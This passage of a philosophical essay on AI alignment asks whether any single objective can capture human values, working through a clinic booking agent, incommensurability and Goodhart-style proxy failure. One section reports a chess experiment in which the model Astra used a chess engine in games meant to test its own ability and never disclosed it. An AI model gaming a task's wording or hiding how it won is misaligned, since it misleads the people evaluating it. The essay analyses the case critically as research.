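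This shows that there need not be a formula, but not that there is none. To argue that there is none, McDowell relies largely on how implausible it seems that any adult's moral outlook would fit into a code. Many readers will agree, but this appeal to experience does not prove that no formula exists.

### Reasons that change direction

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives a more specific account of why codes fail. His view, known as holism about reasons, is that any fact that is a reason for an action in one case could be a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark would be funny, which can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or irrelevant. At the clinic, if a patient has seen Dr Lee before, that is normally a reason to book Dr Lee again. But it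 is a reason to book someone else if she has complained about Dr Lee, and it hardly matters if she only wants a flu jab.

A fixed weight on seeing the same doctor cannot give the right answer for all three patients, but a varying weight can, for example +3 normally, −5 after a complaint and 0 for a vaccination. Dancy's opponents argue more generally that reasons may change direction according to rules that someone could write down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them argue that people can reliably judge a full range of new situations only if a finite number of considerations, and of circumstances that strengthen or cancel them, work in regular ways. Dancy replies that, if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, doubts that every reason can change direction, since the fact that an act causes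 suffering to a non-rational being seems always to count against it.

The two camps typically agree that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, and this is the most important point for optimisation. It follows that some function maps a complete description of each situation to the correct verdict, where there is one. Philosophers on both sides do not call this function a moral principle, because it would be a huge list, full of irrelevant detail, that explained nothing. But an objective only has to give the better action a better score, not explain why it is better. Such an objective may therefore exist even if morality is uncodifiable, though it would be hard to write down and might need a description of the whole world as its input.

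### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have reached a similar conclusion without making any claim about the nature of morality. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward to a contract. Ideally, an employer would write a contract that specifies what the worker will receive for every action in every circumstance, but nobody manages to do this. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

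Some gaps in contracts arise because the parties cannot imagine every circumstance, others because thinking and drafting cost money or because a court could not verify what happened. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to know more later or to have a third party fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in reward design and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. This claim is weaker than uncodifiability, because the list might be finite but too expensive to write. The distinction makes little difference to the clinic's managers, who could not write the full list in either case.

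Yet incomplete contracts work tolerably well between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract paid only for boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to human contracts. Someone who ignores those terms may have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed.

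A general penalty for disturbing the surroundings would not reproduce this. The boxes might hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the patients might consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want systems that can consult norms outside their own reward, as the worker does. Without being told, the booking agent would then avoid leaving the reason for a patient's visit on a shared answering machine.

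They also suggest basing the reward partly on the wider results of a task. A photo-tagging system might earn reward for correct tags and also for how well its company keeps staff and avoids bad publicity. At the clinic, a reward term for complaints could penalise some offences no one had thought to list, but only those that patients complain about.

### An evaluator that reads the whole situation

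The strongest counterargument from defenders of optimisation is that modern objectives are often not lists of features. A developer can train a model to score replies after reading the whole exchange, including the login and the patient's file, without specifying the caller's identity as a variable. If the training examples include owners and strangers, the model can learn to score the same reply differently for each. Its scoring is still an objective because it gives every reply a number, even though nobody could write it out as a set of rules.

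Models trained on written principles also have to interpret them in context. Zhou and colleagues mention constitutional training, which uses explicit principles and feedback from AI, and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety specifications before it answers. A principle such as "protect patients' privacy" has as much open texture as Hart's rule about vehicles. Like a judge, the model has to work out what the principle requires when the caller is a patient's son.

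The critics' premise might also rule out good human judgement. A good receptionist has a finite brain and learned the job from a finite number of cases, so her knowledge can't be an endless list. If finite experience is enough for her, the lack of a complete code cannot by itself show that it is not enough for a machine. Dancy's own position supports the defender. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Ethics without Principles* describes an imaginary agent, Patty, who accepts no moral principles but behaves predictably because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case.

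Some critics object to training such evaluators on human preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that alignment with "human rewards" assumes that preferences are static, complete and independent of context and society. They would instead align a system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. For the clinic, the standard would be what a good receptionist would do, which is not always what raters like best. Reading the whole exchange doesn't solve this problem. A rater may prefer a reply because it is true, cautious, polite or short, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, the preference alone does not record which. An evaluator could learn that courteous refusals score well without learning when to refuse. Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the raters' reasons too.

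In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that any concretely specified objective function covers only part of what people value, and that robust alignment requires communication in language. An evaluator that reads and weighs ordinary language partly meets that requirement, though LaCroix does not claim that such communication is enough for alignment.

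An evaluator also cannot use information that never reaches it. Suppose a patient and a former partner who knows her password type the same request from the same account. The two-caller proof applies again, however sophisticated the evaluator is. A human receptionist reading the message could not tell them apart either, so the problem is missing information rather than a weakness specific to objectives. A sensible agent or receptionist would ask a question that only the patient could answer.

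What remains is the worry about unfamiliar situations. Many different evaluators could agree on every training example and part company elsewhere, as Wittgenstein's pupil did after 1000. Zhou and colleagues concede that their own remedy, which would route each context to its own objectives, might do well on familiar categories and fail on new tasks, hostile prompts, unclear intentions or new tools. Human judgement has limits of this kind as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the view that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in utterly novel circumstances. But people extend their lessons against a background of shared human life, if McDowell is right, and it is an empirical question how much of that background a model acquires from human writing. (Zhou and colleagues' test for when a single score suffices includes stress cases for this reason.)

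### A chess test with one undefined word

A small experiment from November 2026 illustrates such failures. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) repeated Dean Valentine's chess test on OpenAI's model Astra. (Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of a task while defeating its purpose.) The instructions said that the test would evaluate Astra's "ability to play chess" against the best chess programs, and that only a win would score. Astra's working environment also contained a chess engine, a program that plays at a very high level, and the instructions did not forbid using it.

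Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a definition, which described it as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines. After reading it, Astra played 5 games without using the engine and lost them all.

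Hoang next looked for a shorter wording with the same effect, trying 41 versions three times each and then testing the five most promising in ten new games each.

| Change to the instructions | Games with engine use |
|---|---|
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
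| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

These samples are small, but large enough to show that wording mattered. Only five of the 25 games were played without the engine, and they were exactly the five with the original definition. If the definition had made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 53,130. The samples are too small to show that the definition works reliably. If Astra would use the engine in 45% of games despite the definition, five games without it would still occur about one time in twenty. They also don't establish that "reasoning" works better than "knowledge", since a gap as wide as 3 to 0 in that direction would arise by luck about one time in ten.

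Hoang concludes that the results weaken the view that Astra knowingly violated a constraint it had understood. They do count against the view that Astra will do anything for a point, because it kept to the definition and lost. But two very different systems would both use the engine before being given the definition and stop afterwards. One sincerely takes "ability" to include the tools at hand. The other knows that the tester wants to see it play unaided, but exploits any gap in the wording. Running more games of the same kind would not show which one Astra is. It would be more informative to ask Astra, in separate sessions with the original wording, what it thought the tester wanted, and compare its answers with how it played.

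Astra's failure to mention the engine is troubling whether or not it sincerely thought the engine was allowed. A one-sentence disclosure would have taken almost no effort and would have let the tester discount the wins. Operational judgement, as Zhou and colleagues define it, would have required that disclosure.

In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that a tester can try every phrasing to see which works, whereas someone who relies on an AI system has to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. The clinic's managers need to know this beforehand because they cannot try 41 wordings on the patient, although they can define "urgent" more carefully after the agent has moved the wrong wound check.

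## Values that cannot be measured or ranked on one scale

Even with a clearer definition of "urgent", the clinic's managers might know exactly what results two policies would have and still be unable to say which is better. Some philosophers attribute this to values that share no common measure. If they are right, an objective that gives every outcome a number may misrepresent what people care about, however much context it includes.

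### Five claims about measurement

Someone who says that you can't put a number on something may mean any of five things.

| Claim | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Nobody has measured the value | The diary shows how often patients see their usual clinician, but no one has counted |
| The value is hard to measure | Patients' trust changes slowly, and surveys pick it up poorly |
| People can only put it in order | Staff can rank three rotas but cannot say how much better one is than the next |
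| Two values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no unit | No unit measures both the fairness of a waiting list and relief from pain |
| Two options are incomparable or on a par | Neither of two good years is better, and they are not equally good |

An hour with the diary would supply the missing count, and better surveys would help measure trust. The staff's ranking of the rotas is enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain, since any scores that respect it will give the best rota the highest score, but it is not enough for choosing between gambles. Suppose one plan gives an even chance of the best or the worst rota, and another gives the middle rota for certain. If the best, middle and worst rotas score 3, 2 and 1, the two plans have the same expected score. With scores of 100, 2 and 1, the gamble has the higher expected score, and with 3, 2.9 and 1, the certain rota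 does. All three sets of scores respect the staff's ranking, so an agent that maximises an expected score needs more information than the ranking provides.

Incommensurable values are less of an obstacle than they sound. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, points out that people can often compare options that no single unit measures. No unit covers both buying a new car and giving the money to Oxfam, yet the gift may be better with respect to moral goodness. (On her account every comparison is in some such respect, even if people leave it unsaid.)

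A single score does not need a natural unit either. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) imagines a shopper who is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Although apples and oranges differ in kind, an economist can assign numbers that reproduce the shopper's ranking if the shopper ranks every pair of bundles consistently. The clinic could combine speed and continuity in the same way. The serious problem for a single score is that people cannot rank some pairs of options at all.

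Writers use "incommensurable" in different senses. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends reserving it for values without a common unit. Wang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* apply it to two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that such options exist often uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument has four premises:

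1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career would be better with slightly higher pay.
3. Even with the higher pay, the legal career would not be better than the musical one.
4. Whatever is better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

If the two original careers were equally good, the better-paid legal career would be better than the musical one. It is not, so the original careers are not equally good. Since neither is better than the other, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

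This contradicts completeness, the axiom that anyone comparing two options must prefer one or be indifferent, but it relies on transitivity. No single score can reproduce these judgements, because if neither original career scores higher, their scores must be equal, and any increase in the legal career's score would then put it ahead.

The clinic's managers can apply this test to their choice between year A, with 312 more patients, and year B, with more continuity of care. If they prefer neither year, they can imagine A with another ten patients. If they still can't choose, they did not value the original two years equally, because if they had, the extra ten patients would have made them prefer A.

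### Why people cannot rank some options

Philosophers disagree about what this shows. The person may just not know which career is better. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, replies with a case in which the chooser is the authority on which option is better. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. The chooser doesn't seem to be missing any information. The example is persuasive but not conclusive. People may compare two pies more exactly than they compare a pie with a sorbet, so someone could notice that the cream improves the pie and still misjudge which dessert they enjoy more.

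John Broome and others attribute hard choices to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not help. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle behind Broome's main argument. The vagueness view is still attractive because language is vague anyway, so the view can explain hard choices without any new relation between values. Ruth Chang objects that people may settle a merely vague question any way they like, but that choosing a career arbitrarily seems to miss what made the choice hard.

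Raz thinks the careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them, but that a choice between incomparable options can still be rational. Someone may take a pear over a banana because they want the pear, even though that desire did not count in the comparison. Ruth Chang finds this unstable. If the desire is relevant, it should have counted from the start, and the pear would have been better. If it is irrelevant, bringing it in changes the question.

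Her own explanation is that the options are on a par, meaning that, unlike equally good options, they differ in value, but the difference favours neither. To show that such options are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and a small difference in creativity should not make the next sculptor incomparable with him, so he is comparable with Michelangelo too. One reason to be wary of this argument is that similar reasoning would show that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald.

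The explanations have different consequences for an objective and for what a machine should do. If ignorance is to blame, a correct ranking of years A and B exists and better evidence might reveal it. If "better" is vague, the managers could sharpen it in several acceptable ways. If the years are incomparable or on a par, no complete ranking is correct. In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang thinks that nothing in the options rules out tossing a coin under uncertainty, vagueness or incomparability, but that a machine should hand the choice back to a person when the options are on a par. Wang disagrees, and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

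### Whether every choice reveals a common scale

One objection is that people do choose careers, and the clinic will settle on a diary, and every such choice gives up some of one value for some of another, which reveals a rate of exchange. If the managers choose year B, they give up 312 appointments for more continuity, and an economist could work out the rate at which they trade one for the other.

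Wang replies that the same choice can come about in different ways. Somebody who flies to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference only by thinking it over. The clinic does pay the economist's price, but that price need not have guided the managers, and next year's choice may imply a different one.

An observer would learn more from repeated choices. Indifferent managers should always take whichever year gets ten extra patients, while managers who cannot rank the years may go on choosing either. But managers who were merely unsure might also go on choosing either, so Wang is right that behaviour alone does not settle the matter.

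A commenter on McCay's post *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* raises the related objection that nearly every action has some chance of trading one value for another, so anyone who took incommensurability seriously would be permanently paralysed. This assumes that a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker standard, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, on which a choice need only be no worse than any alternative. By that standard both careers are justified, and the person can choose either.

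### Several scores in place of one

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann published a version of expected-utility theory without the completeness axiom. Under it, a single utility function can agree with every preference a person has, but it also ranks the pairs that the person leaves unranked. A set of utility functions can avoid this:

A is at least as good as B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in the set

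Here E[u(A)] is the expected utility of A. If the functions disagree, the options stay unranked.

Suppose the managers think that one percentage point of continuity is worth somewhere between 5 and 20 extra patients, and that no exact figure in that range is the right one. Each figure k gives a different score:

score = patients + k × percentage of patients who see their usual clinician

| Year | Patients | Continuity | Score at k = 5 | Score at k = 20 |
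|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,400 | 40% | 10,600 | 11,200 |
| A with ten more patients | 10,410 | 40% | 10,610 | 11,210 |
| B | 10,088 | 70% | 10,438 | 11,488 |
| C | 10,100 | 65% | 10,425 | 11,400 |

A is better than B at k = 5 and worse at k = 20, so the two are unranked. Adding ten patients does not change that, as the small-improvement argument requires. B is better than C at every permitted k, so it ranks above C even though C has 12 more patients.

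An optimiser can use the set to discard any option that another beats at every permitted k, which here removes C. Choosing between A and B requires another rule. A cautious designer could choose the year whose lowest score is highest, which is A, at 10,600. But suppose the clinic instead subtracts k for each percentage point of patients who do *not* see their usual clinician. At each k, the gap between any two years stays the same. The lowest scores, however, are now 9,200 for A and 9,488 for B, so the cautious rule picks B, even though the change in scoring makes no difference to patients.

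Picking arbitrarily between unranked plans can leave an agent with a worse plan than it started with. It could switch from plan A with ten extra patients to plan B, and then from B to A without the extra patients, losing ten patients in two permissible steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Broome's answer to such cases, which is that choosing law over music is also choosing law over any less successful career in music. An agent could follow this by refusing any plan worse than one it has already given up, but it would have to remember what it gave up.

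A set of scores also implies an answer to a puzzle about risk that the philosopher Caspar Hare raised. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a flu outbreak. Plan X leads to year A with ten extra patients if the outbreak happens and year B with ten extra patients if it doesn't. Plan Y leads to B if the outbreak happens and A if it doesn't. X's expected score is ten points higher at every k, so the set ranks X first. Yet whether or not the outbreak happens, the year under X is not better than the year under Y. Anyone who concludes from this that X is no better than Y needs a rule other than agreement among expected scores.

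### Hard choices for AI agents

Wang argues that current AI agents have two limitations. The Identification Problem is that they cannot tell two unranked options from a tie or from a choice with a clear answer. The Resolution Problem is that, even if they could tell the difference, they could not reach a preference by deliberating, as people sometimes do.

Wang argues that neither of the usual forms of multi-objective optimisation escapes the Identification Problem. A weighted sum always ranks one option above another or ties them. Pareto optimisation keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. In a liver-transplant study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, showed which ones were Pareto optimal, and left the final choice to policymakers. This is useful, but a Pareto list mixes hard choices with easy ones.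 It would include A, B and C, although the managers clearly prefer B to C. In Wang's starker example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on the list.

This matters for alignment because an agent that needs exact weights cannot match people who hold that no exact weights are right. Data about human choices will also mislead it, since an arbitrary pick looks like a preference. Wang adds that people may reasonably distrust an agent that finds no choice hard. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, and people would think something was wrong with him if he had found the choice easy. This worry seems weaker than the others because, as Wang acknowledges, people have long delegated choices to ordinary programs, which don't find any choice hard either.

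Language models readily say that a choice is hard. Wang regards this as role play, because the model is predicting text rather than weighing Lisbon's prices against Barcelona's architecture. But under Zhou and colleagues' behavioural definition of judgement, the model would only need to identify the hard choices reliably. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to do this from labelled examples, but doubts that ordinary respondents can distinguish an unranked pair from a tie or from their own uncertainty. The small-improvement test might avoid part of this difficulty, because respondents would only have to choose, see one option slightly improved, and choose again.

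Wang suggests addressing the Identification Problem with an agent that contains several reward models, each with slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option if all the models favour it, and treats the choice as hard if they conflict. This is close to the managers' set of scores. Wang explores the idea without building it, but if it works, the problem affects only agents that must produce a single ranking, and Wang's agent would still rely mostly on optimised scores.

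Someone would have to choose the models, which at the clinic means explaining why a k of 5 is permitted and a k of 4 is not. The agent would also report trivial conflicts. For example, it could not rank a year with 10,390 patients and 41% continuity against A, but the wrong choice would lose at most the equivalent of ten patients at any permitted k. Choosing A over B could lose the equivalent of 288. The agent could use the size of the conflict to help decide whether to choose an option itself or ask.

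The Resolution Problem is more fundamental. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation that changes the agent's own priorities. If Sartre's student had decided to fight through such deliberation, he would have changed who he was. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives with comparable independence, because humans design the procedures for any revision. This claim rests on expert opinion, not proof. Wang is also unsure whether developers should want to remove the limit, since an agent that could change its objectives might come to pursue harmful ones.

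The clinic probably doesn't need such an agent. Its managers need a defensible decision between A and B that the agent will then stick to, and they can work out for themselves what they value. Leaving this to people won't work everywhere. Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and possibly dangerous.

### Boundaries that cannot be traded

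A manager who refuses to give up patients' privacy for more appointments has no doubt about which comes first. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that optimisers cannot hold a boundary of this kind. On Sarma's account, a system governed by norms must rule out some acts entirely instead of weighing them against their benefits, and must have a mechanism that detects when it is about to commit one and stops it. Training on human feedback instead combines every value into one reward, so Sarma argues that a system will sacrifice accuracy worth 100 points whenever doing so brings 101 points of user satisfaction.

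Sarma calls the missing capacity "incommensurability", but it is closer to what Ruth Chang calls trumping, where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. Such values can be compared, because the same one always ranks higher.

Sarma's example is sound for a weighted sum in which satisfaction can rise far enough. Constrained optimisation works differently. It removes the forbidden actions first and then takes the best of the rest:

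maximise f(x) over all x in P

Here f is the score and P is the set of permitted actions. If giving a stranger a patient's phone number is outside P, the agent won't do it whether it scores 101 points or a million, because it compares the scores of permitted actions only.

Sarma rejects this reply, arguing that a filter is external management and that needing one confirms the optimiser does not hold the boundary itself. But this objection only concerns which component enforces the boundary. Patients need the whole agent to keep their numbers private, and an agent can contain both a score and a constraint. Sarma also leaves open, as a design question, whether a component outside the optimisation could supply the missing control. The claimed impossibility therefore covers only systems in which maximising an objective determines every step.

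Sarma argues that strict priority also fails, because the point at which a system stops improving its first objective and turns to the second reveals a rate of exchange between them. This is true if the rule sets a threshold for the first objective. But if safety has strict priority over speed and there is no threshold, no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety.

The constrained agent still faces two difficulties. First, somebody has to say what belongs in P, and Sarma, like McDowell, holds that no finite list of rules is enough. Second, almost any booking carries a tiny chance of a leak, so a constraint that tolerated no risk would leave P empty. If the designers allow one chance in a million, they have traded a little privacy for service, though they did it once, in advance, and where others can inspect the decision. A careful receptionist who answers the phone accepts a similar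 risk.

It is also doubtful that a trained language model is a maximiser in Sarma's sense, because it normally produces text without consulting the reward it was trained on. Sarma draws a similar distinction in defence of people, who can override their urges even though evolution shaped their minds for reproductive success. The same might be true of a trained model unless some further argument rules it out. Sarma cites jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks show that trained refusals are unreliable, which should worry the clinic, but they don't show that a model would give up a boundary in exchange for enough of something else.

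### When the measure replaces the value

People can also lose sight of the richer value that a number was meant to serve. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming, and who are then offered a simple version of those values, often a number, by an institution or device. The simple version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their own circumstances.

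Nguyen tells of a relative whose long-planned European holiday with two friends revolved around the friends' step counters. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps. They had a clear number for walking but none for the opera, and Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Nguyen draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of what happened after a magazine began ranking American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants compared the schools' differing missions and asked what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants chose mainly by rank, and most schools abandoned distinctive missions that the ranking formula did not reward.

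Nguyen accepts that the schools may only have been responding to incentives, since they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings. Some students had incentives too, because employers also look at rankings. Incentives less easily explain how governments responded to the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life. Its makers warned that it was a gross oversimplification and attached no concrete rewards to it, yet governments came to care deeply about their positions.

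Someone can use a proxy without value capture, for example by following a step count for a few months, asking whether they feel healthier, and then keeping, changing or dropping it. The clinic's managers might begin by treating the weekly count the same way. Nguyen warns of a less visible form of value capture, application capture, in which people still describe their values as before but judge each particular case by the metric. The managers would still say that continuity matters, but they would call any week with 200 patients a good one.

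The managers would then find it easy to choose year A over year B because A has 312 more patients, and they would no longer notice what they were giving up. This differs from reward hacking because the agent need not exploit any gap between the measure and what its managers want. They would want a full diary and get one, but nobody at the clinic would be left to point out what the objective omits.

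Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always wrong. A shared number can motivate people and makes decisions easy to justify. But it fits local circumstances poorly, because a large institution needs measures it can count the same way everywhere. A practice full of elderly patients with long-term illnesses needs continuity more than a walk-in clinic beside a railway station does, but a regional target for patients seen would be the same for both. Regular reviews would help the managers only if they covered something besides the count, such as whether the receptionists still trust the diary.

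## What happens when a partial measure is maximised

The clinic's managers could keep continuity of care in mind and still lose it if the agent that runs their diary works only to raise the weekly count. Such cases are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It doesn't explain why the measure fails or predict when it will fail or how badly, though people often cite it as an explanation.

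### Why the uncounted features sink

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, offer a reason. They describe a state of the world by n features, all of them good, so that more of any one is better if the others stay the same. True utility depends on all n features, but the proxy depends on only k of them:

- true utility: u(s₁, …, sₙ)
- proxy: û(s₁, …, sₖ), with k < n
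- resource limit: c(s₁, …, sₙ) ≤ 0

Each feature has a floor, its lowest possible value, and raising any feature uses up some of the limited resource. The system changes the state bit by bit, along any path, until the proxy approaches the highest value the limit allows.

Their example is a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four features, and their squares can total at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. If no feature can go below zero, the proxy is highest when the two measured features are each about 7.1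 and the other two are zero, which gives a true utility of about 14.1. Setting all four features to 5 would give 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system settles at the maximum of any such proxy, every omitted feature is at its floor. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource and leave the proxy unchanged. Spending the freed resource on a measured feature would then raise the proxy, so the system can't have been at the maximum. The booking agent can therefore destroy continuity without having any goal of reducing it, because its proxy omits continuity.

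The proof assumes that every feature competes for the same resource, so the theorem doesn't cover omitted features that help the measured ones. The assumption is plausible for continuity, because holding slots for a familiar doctor reduces the number of appointments the clinic can offer. It is less plausible for the receptionists' trust in the diary. If staff work faster when they trust the diary, that trust saves time, and an agent that maximised the count might well preserve it.

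### A case small enough to check by hand

Neth illustrates the theorem with two features, happiness and beauty. They could equally be the clinic's appointments, x, and its continuity, y, each on a suitable scale and neither below zero. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before, so an uneven state uses more than an even one with the same total. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32 and the true utility is 6.64. The proxy is highest when y is zero. Then 2ʸ is 1, which leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so x and the true utility are both about 4.25.

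Suppose the clinic starts at (3, 3), where it still has some slack. It could use up the slack first and then trade continuity for appointments.

| Stage | x (counted) | y (not counted) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Slack used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading y for x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Still trading | 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Maximum of the proxy | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The counted feature, x, improves at every stage, so someone who watched only x would see steady progress. Over the last two stages, x gains a quarter of a unit while y loses two units.

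If the clinic had started at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, the same end point would have been a slight improvement. But if x had risen first, the clinic would have passed through (4, 2), where true utility is 6, much higher than at the end point.

Neth suggests two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best feasible state minus the value at the proxy's maximum, which here is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Actual proxy loss uses the starting point instead of the best feasible state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where the negative sign means a gain. The managers would do better to find out what they really care about and maximise that than to maximise x, provided that doing so used up less than 2.4 in the same units.

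### When does maximising a proxy do harm?

Reducing the omitted features to their minimum is not always bad. Neth gives a case in which the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much utility, so the best state puts everything into y, and maximising the proxy produces that state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell separate harmful cases from harmless ones using a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of states that respect the resource limit and reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the limit or brings true utility below that level. Given Compactness, maximising a proxy eventually brings true utility below any given level, provided that some feature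 the proxy omits can fall low enough.

Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso about floors. The clinic's example satisfies Compactness, but the clinic that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because continuity reaches zero and can fall no further. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound, and surely a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we replace x + y with an increasing function of x + y that flattens out at both ends and never drops below zero. It ranks every state as before, and the proxy still pushes the clinic into the same corner. But every state now has a utility of at least zero, so the set of states that reach that level is unbounded and Compactness fails.

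Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, some omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one.

Minimal Balance implies that the proxy's maximum is not the best feasible state. Actual Balance also implies that maximising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than they are today. At (3, 3) Actual Balance holds, because no state without continuity does better than 4.25 and the clinic already has 6. At (2, 2) Actual Balance fails, but Minimal Balance still holds.

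The replacements also assume less about human values than Compactness does. Minimal Balance assumes only that there is some fact about which states are best. Actual Balance assumes an ordering of states, but the ordering can be incomplete, so a manager who cannot rank 312 extra patients against more continuity could still accept it. She would only have to judge that a clinic where nobody ever saw a familiar doctor would be worse than today's, however many patients it treated.

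The theorem shows that the omitted feature will sink to its floor, and Actual Balance is the condition that this would be worse than the present. Given the theorem, assuming Actual Balance therefore comes close to assuming the conclusion. The real dispute is whether the condition holds, which mathematics can't settle. Neth argues that it does because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and there is usually some reason for the way things are. This seems right for a practice whose patients depend on continuity, but a walk-in clinic may have almost no continuity to lose.

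### The long run, and a proxy that omits nothing

All these results describe where the process ends, but not how long it takes to get there. On the route from (3, 3), true utility stays above its starting level until x reaches 4, so a clinic that stopped before then would have gained from using the proxy. Predicting how soon the harm begins would require assumptions about the route, which the model doesn't include. Neth concedes this, recalling John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it foolish to hope that we will be dead before proxies fail.

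A proxy can go wrong even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly rewarding a means as if it were an end can produce severe misalignment. In a simplified version of its example, reaching the real goal earns 1,000 points but takes 100 steps each time, an average of 10 points a step. A stage on the way is worth nothing in itself, but the proxy gives 50 points for each step spent there. An agent that maximises its average proxy points per step therefore stays at that stage for good, even though the proxy covers every state and is wrong about only one. At the clinic, a small bonus for every booking, meant to encourage the agent towards a completed visit, could have the same effect if cancelling and rebooking also earned it.

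### Too broad to write or too narrow to trust

Neth draws a dilemma from the model. A broad utility function covers everything people care about, but nobody can write it down and use it. People can write down a narrow one, such as profit or patients seen, but it fails when somebody maximises it for long enough. Requiring only that a system's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility does not help, because a system that maximises the weekly count obeys them too.

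Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility if the system must hold every omitted feature constant. With continuity held at 3, the clinic can raise x to 3.58 and get a true utility of 6.58, close to the best possible. They also prove that the process converges on the best state if, under the same constraint, people keep changing which features the proxy includes, always pairing those that currently matter most with those that matter least. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its importance, and that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

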